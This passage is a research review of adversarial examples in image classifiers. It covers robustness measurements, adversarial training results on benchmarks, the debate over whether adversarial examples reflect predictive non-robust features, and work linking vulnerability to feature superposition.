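| Network | Images | DeepFool | L-BFGS search | Fast gradient sign | 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.036 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
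| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 | 0.0025 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 | 0.0026 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that an imprecise search can make a classifier look more robust than it is. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet appears more robust than CaffeNet when tested with the fast gradient sign method, but less robust when tested with DeepFool. The robustness figures from the fast gradient sign method are also high because the researchers used one perturbation size, ε, for all the images in a collection, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

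The measured distances shrink as the number of inputs grows, as the linear account predicts. They are close to the estimate for ImageNet, but three to six times larger than the estimate for MNIST. The estimate does not account for how well a network has separated its classes, and nearly all MNIST digits are easy to classify, so the close match on ImageNet may be partly luck.

### Flat boundaries and random noise

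The shape of the boundary helps explain why networks tolerate random noise so well. If the boundary near an image is flat, only about 1/√*n* of a random change's length points towards it, so a random change has to be about √*n* times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary. For CaffeNet, √*n* is 393 and the shortest change is about 0.0027 times as long as the image, so random noise would have to be about 1.06 times as long as the image to cross the boundary.

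*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi et al., 2016) extends this reasoning to curved boundaries. It proves bounds that depend on the curvature and confirms that a classifier is robust to random noise if its boundary curves little enough. A boundary that curved tightly around an image could be close to it in random directions too.

They also analyse a case between random noise and the worst possible change, in which someone chooses the most damaging change within a random subspace. For a flat boundary and a subspace of *k* dimensions, this change must be about √(*n*/*k*) times as long as the shortest misclassifying change in any direction. With 1% of the dimensions available, the factor is only 10. For CaffeNet, that would be about 2.7% of the image's length, so blocking most directions at random would provide little protection.

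### One change for most images

The changes described so far are each specific to one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) shows that a single small change can mislead a network on most natural images. A change computed from a fairly small set of training images also works on new ones. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that the method builds on DeepFool, gradually pushing images across class boundaries, and that the changes also transfer well between networks.

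These changes are larger than the ones made for a single image. The survey gives their size as 4% and notes that they are often barely visible. This is about 15 times the average distance DeepFool found for CaffeNet, but far smaller than the random noise needed to cross a flat boundary.

If the nearest boundaries of different images faced in unrelated directions, a single fixed change would act like random noise on most images, and at 4% it would rarely change the classification. Its success therefore suggests that many boundaries face in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the particular point in space.

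### How robust are the best classifiers?

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging images an attack can find near the training images:

min over weights of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(*x* + δ, *y*)

For each image *x* with label *y*, the attack searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method as the attack and trained on both altered and ordinary images. The maxout network's error on images altered by the same method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size per pixel left the error at 86.2%, because a random change usually has little effect on the loss.

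A one-step attack is an easy test. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench collects the results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust classifier in each category. In the three categories below, the attack may change every pixel value by up to the stated limit.

| Images | Limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
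|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

This is a large improvement on AlexNet, which failed on all 64 photographs at an average distortion of 0.0065, less than half of 4/255. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so it also understates what is possible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% on ImageNet with the same limit. They trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished on full-size images with a three-step attack.

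More data also helps on small images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 together with 50 million images from a diffusion model. It correctly classified 74.97% of images under AutoAttack, almost as many as the leaderboard's best model, and 95.76% of unaltered images, about 2 points more than that model. In a shorter run with a smaller model, accuracy under a somewhat weaker attack rose from 56.9% with only real CIFAR-10 images to 73.8% when 90% of the training images were generated.

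Robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a related design, and the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because every network there had an ordinary counterpart of a matching design, while many of the CIFAR comparisons used a related one.

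An image that survives AutoAttack may still have misclassified neighbours that a better search would find. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves that the classifier is robust within a given radius. This share can't exceed the accuracy under attack at the same radius. The study uses a convolutional network of only seven layers, and a radius of 1/255 for photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a vision transformer designed for such proofs, but reports that it doesn't yet match the best designs.

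We should not expect any classifier to reach 100% on these tests, because some of the changes alter what people see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that its best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. People who labelled these images were about 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals. Using judgements from people and GPT-4, the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. The other 1,902, about 19% of the test set, still count as errors by the classifier.

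## What nearby errors say about the learned features

A tiny change to a photograph can cause a classifier to mislabel it, even if it labelled the original correctly, for two reasons. Training may have left a flaw in the classifier, such as a boundary that bends sharply to fit a few mislabelled photographs. Or the change may have altered a pattern that helps predict labels, although people can't see it. In the second case the classifier is making good use of its training data, and repairing flaws would not remove the error. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples arise in the second way.

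### Patterns that predict labels but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labeled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but not after such changes.

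Suppose images have two pixels, which average (1, 0.2) in one class and (−1, −0.2) in the other. Within each class, both pixels vary normally, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of the first pixel gives the right label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second 98% of the time. The second pixel predicts the label better, but it is non-robust. An attacker who can change each image by a length of 0.3 can push the second pixel's average in the first class from 0.2 to below zero, but can only lower the first pixel's average from 1 to 0.7.

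Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favours the second pixel. The most accurate weighting divides each class average by the pixel's variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. This classifier labels about 99% of unaltered images correctly, but only about 33% after the worst changes of length 0.3.

### Filtering photographs through a robust classifier

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set without them. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, against changes of length up to 0.5, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. For each training photograph, they picked another photograph at random and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust classifier's last layer before the class scores. They gave the result the label of the photograph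 whose activations it matched.

Inversion acts as a filter here because patterns that the robust classifier does not use stay roughly as they were in the randomly chosen photograph, so they no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on the filtered images in the ordinary way, then repeated the procedure, inverting an ordinary classifier instead of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs.

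| Training images and method | Unaltered | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through the robust classifier, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered through an ordinary classifier, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

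The third classifier was trained without attacks, so its robustness must come from its training images, but it is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Against changes up to 0.25, a classifier of this kind correctly classified 77% of the filtered images it had trained on, 62% of new filtered images and 48% of ordinary test photographs. Its robustness therefore fell both from training images to new ones and from filtered images to ordinary ones.

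The control in the last row used images filtered through an ordinary classifier. These images mostly look like the random photographs they started as, so a person would say that their labels are wrong. Yet a new classifier trained on them labeled almost 88% of ordinary photographs correctly. The results were the same when the new classifier had a different architecture, so it is unlikely that the images just encoded the first network's weights.

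### Learning from wrong labels

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples as training data. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, and trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version and used the next class on the list in the other, so that every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". They then tested the new classifiers on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

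| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is the cleaner test because guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups, and 118 of the classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score 58% if the test set keeps ImageNet's equal class sizes.

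In the next-class version, visible shapes and the small changes lead to different labels for ordinary photographs. A classifier that had learned from shapes would label an ordinary frog "horse", because every frog in its training set had that label, while one that had learned from the small changes would label it "frog". The new classifier gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test photographs and the next label to 16.2%, so it relied more on the small changes. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust classifier to make the changes, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Changes of that size evidently carry little information about the target class unless they use patterns that the robust classifier has learned to ignore.

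The same idea would explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs may learn the same non-robust features, so changing those features could mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

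### Objections and counterexamples

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that robust features also carried some information about the labels in the random-label experiment. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, at 1.1, and half are dogs, at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and the average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1, so a classifier could learn the right rule from this visible feature. If the labels are always swapped, the images labelled "cat" are all dogs at −0.9, and a classifier using the feature would learn the wrong rule.

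Goh measured this by training linear classifiers on ten provably robust features. They reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the random-label images but only 6.81% with the next-class images. Some of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-label images may therefore come from robust features, but the 43.7% from the next-class images is much harder to explain that way.

Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by making adversarial examples that carry no such features. The search raises the target class's probability in one ResNet-18 while keeping the original label in ten others trained from different random starts. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave them the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

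Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A classifier trained on these examples got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right and gave the next label to 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible shapes, as a person would. A classifier trained on examples from the ordinary attack got 23.7% right and gave the next label to 40.4%. This confirms that ordinary attacks carry some predictive information, but the classifier relied more on visible shapes, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. When the ordinary attack's changes were limited by total length, the classifier relied slightly more on the small changes, as Ilyas and colleagues had found, getting 33.2% right and giving the next label to 27.3%.

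Nearby errors can also arise when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran built a task with all-black and all-white images, where black is −1 and white is 1, then added slight pixel noise and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the errors came from fitting the wrong labels.

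In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be flaws. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer also taught models nothing. That is fair, and it leaves a narrower claim than the original paper's title suggests, namely that some adversarial examples are flaws and that the usual attacks find at least some that exploit predictive patterns.

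The usefulness of those patterns depends on the kind of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made robust and non-robust versions of Tiny ImageNet and trained networks on them, with and without labels. They then measured how accurate a linear classifier was when it used each network's representation, relative to one learned from ordinary photographs. Training with labels on the non-robust images gave 64.5% of the usual accuracy. Training a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, gave 14.1% with the non-robust images and 86.1% with the robust ones.

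Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their evidence shows that these features are of little use for learning about images in general. A network that learns to restore pixels, for example, gains little from detecting a faint pattern whose only use is to separate classes. But the evidence doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the features predict labels.

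They also question the first experiment. A classifier trained on the robust images showed only limited robustness under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, when each pixel could change only up to a set amount. Ilyas and colleagues had instead limited the total length of the change across all pixels, and running their attack for up to 2,500 steps had barely lowered the robustness they measured. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the different limits.

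### Inverting and maximising robust classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues also warn that an image prior can hide patterns the network uses. The alternative is to train the network adversarially and then leave out the prior.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed a source photograph by gradient descent to make its activations in the last layer before the class scores match those of a target photograph. They did this with two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one robust, and added no smoothness penalty or other prior. For the ordinary network, the result often still looked like the source, although its activations nearly matched the target's. For the robust network, it looked like the target, whichever source they started from. This also worked for photographs from classes absent from the training set.

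Maximising single units gave a similar contrast. Images made with the ordinary network tended to look meaningless or to resemble the starting point. With the robust network, maximising a given unit produced much the same recognisable pattern from different photographs and from noise. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that most excited the unit, which is useful evidence that it was not an artefact of the search.

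In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied the method to class labels. They fitted a normal distribution to the training photographs of each class, drew a blurry starting image from it, and followed the gradient towards the class within a fixed distance of that start. The starting image supplies typical colours and a rough layout, so the method still relies partly on a prior, but the detail has to come from the classifier.

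The pictures scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and they cover many classes. BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. But BigGAN did much better on a measure that compares generated images with the distribution of real ones, scoring 7.4 against 36.0 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer to the scoring network and make it confident. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence of realism.

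The same procedure can turn an image of a horse into one of a zebra by following the gradient of a classifier that separates the two. This went wrong with one robust classifier. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on such a simple task may rely on the background instead of the animal. A robust network can still learn the wrong visible clue, but its robustness may make the mistake easier to see.

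Adversarial training may not be the only way to get this effect. In the same replies to comments, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small change to an image can move each layer's activations, relative to the typical distance between two images. The first few layers of ordinarily trained AlexNet and VGG networks were almost as stable as those of a robust ResNet. Those layers also worked for style transfer, which gives one picture the textures of another by matching activations. The less stable later layers failed. The comparison covers only a few networks, but it links stability to usable pictures even without adversarial training.

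### Why the gradients look meaningful

A robust classifier's gradient often shows recognisable parts of an object, while an ordinary classifier's looks like noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model.

Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation for the simple case of two normally distributed classes. They prove that adversarial training leaves the estimated class averages unchanged but makes the classifier behave as if the pixels varied more than they do. Suppose adversarial training adds 1 to each variance in the two-pixel example (the true formula is more complicated). The weights then change from 1 and 20 to 0.5 and about 0.2. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages falls from 76 degrees to 10 degrees, so following the gradient moves an image almost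 straight from one class towards the other.

The new classifier labels about 86% of unaltered images correctly, down from 99%. After the worst changes of length 0.3, it labels 78% correctly, up from 33%. The theorem guarantees less than this example shows, only that the largest angle over all possible class averages is smaller for the robust classifier. It also covers only linear classifiers, and the difference between the average dog and the average cat is a blur, so the theorem can't by itself explain why eyes and fur appear.

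Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later proposed an explanation based on robustness to changes that lead away from natural images. A gradient has no component in a direction that leaves the score unchanged, so if a classifier's score is unaffected by changes that no natural image would show, its gradient can only point towards changes that natural images do show. This would explain why eyes and fur appear, whether or not the classifier uses them as people do.

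Slower-changing scores alone can't explain the pictures from robust classifiers. Halving every weight of a linear classifier halves the rate at which its score changes, but the gradient keeps its direction, so its picture looks the same. In the two-pixel example, robust training shortens the gradient and also changes its direction.

Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the source photograph and measured how closely it could match the target's activations. The search found a close match near the source in the ordinary network, but in the robust network it needed a limit much larger than the changes used in training. Training against tiny changes had therefore altered the robust network's behaviour far from the training photographs.

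The case for human-like features is weaker than it looks from the pictures, because Jacobsen reported that robust classifiers can miss changes that alter the true class. Robust training teaches a classifier to ignore small changes that people also ignore, without teaching it to notice everything people notice.

### Interference between features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) investigate superposition, the sharing of units among features, as a possible cause of these errors. In the earlier example, features A, B and C, with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, lie 120 degrees apart in two units. Projecting the activations onto A's direction gives a readout of *a* − 0.5*b* − 0.5*c*. Lowering *b* and *c* by 0.1 each therefore raises the readout of A by 0.1, although *a* hasn't changed.

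Such effects add up when many features share a layer. If 100 features spread their directions evenly over 20 units, the most damaging change of a given length moves a readout √5 (about 2.2) times as far as it would if every feature had its own unit. An attack could exploit this again at each layer. The attack would look like noise because it would slightly change many unrelated features.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since the network stores more features when they are rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, meaning a small change to the input increased the reconstruction error more, but vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs.

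In the reverse direction, adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per unit, even when the features were equally rare. These networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) uses a toy task closer to classification. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. Suppose four classes share two units as opposite pairs, A with C and B with D, and an input has evidence of 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B and none for C or D. Raising the evidence for C by 0.1 lowers A's readout to 0.4, below B's 0.45, so the network outputs B even though A still has the most evidence.

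Interference doesn't always cause such errors. If the directions for three classes are 120 degrees apart, each readout equals 1.5 times the class's own evidence minus half the total evidence. The subtracted amount is the same for all three, so the class with the most evidence still has the highest readout. Whether superposition makes a classifier vulnerable therefore depends on how the directions are arranged.

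In the toy networks, Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition through the number of units. When there were as many units as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. With a fixed number of units, adding classes steadily lowered accuracy under attack. The attacks also closely followed the direction that the arrangement predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is less impressive because the main toy network is linear, and the gradient of the gap between two scores in a linear network is exactly the predicted direction.

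The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. But in that case evidence for one class also helps to predict its neighbours, so even here it is hard to separate interference from the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

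### What the image experiments establish

Nobody can count the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that the more robust networks have less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation.

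Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier studies in which adversarial training lowered the rank of a network's representations, so that the activations varied in fewer directions. Such activations might be easier to reconstruct whether or not features shared units. Comparing the sparse autoencoders with an ordinary linear compression of the same size would help to separate this explanation from one based on how features share units.

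Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, photographs activated 126 features on average, and versions altered by a many-step attack activated 351. This is consistent with the attack working through many features at once, but versions altered by a one-step attack activated only 128. The autoencoder was also trained on ordinary photographs, so it may need more features to describe unusual activations.

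Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the class scores in vision transformers to a chosen number of units. For each successful attack, they used the final weights to predict its effect on the scores of every class except the original label and the new one, then compared this prediction with the attack's estimated effect. The correlation fell from 0.89 with two units to 0.16 with ten on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100 on CIFAR-100.

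Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. With only two units, an attack that raises one class score almost inevitably changes the others in a fixed pattern. The experiment shows that interference shapes attacks on a narrow layer, but the low correlation for ten units suggests that interference explains little of the attacks' structure when each class can have its own direction. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, brought the correlation back up to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because the activations then varied in only a few directions.

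In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis established that causation runs in both directions between superposition and vulnerability, and Stevinson and colleagues established that superposition can cause vulnerability. In image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis have indirect evidence that robust training reduces superposition, and Stevinson and colleagues have evidence about the form of attacks. The missing experiment would reduce superposition throughout a real classifier, without changing its accuracy or training images, and measure whether the nearest errors move farther away. Gorton and Lewis say that no method exists for reducing superposition this way.

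Results from related interventions seem to conflict on whether interference between features makes networks more vulnerable. Leavitt and Morcos's less selective networks were more vulnerable, as one might expect if their units carried more unrelated features. But Leavitt and Morcos also cite studies in which forcing representations to have a lower rank improved robustness, even though squeezing the same classes into fewer dimensions should increase interference. Both findings could hold if the lower rank also made the network drop some of its features, but testing that would require a way to count them.
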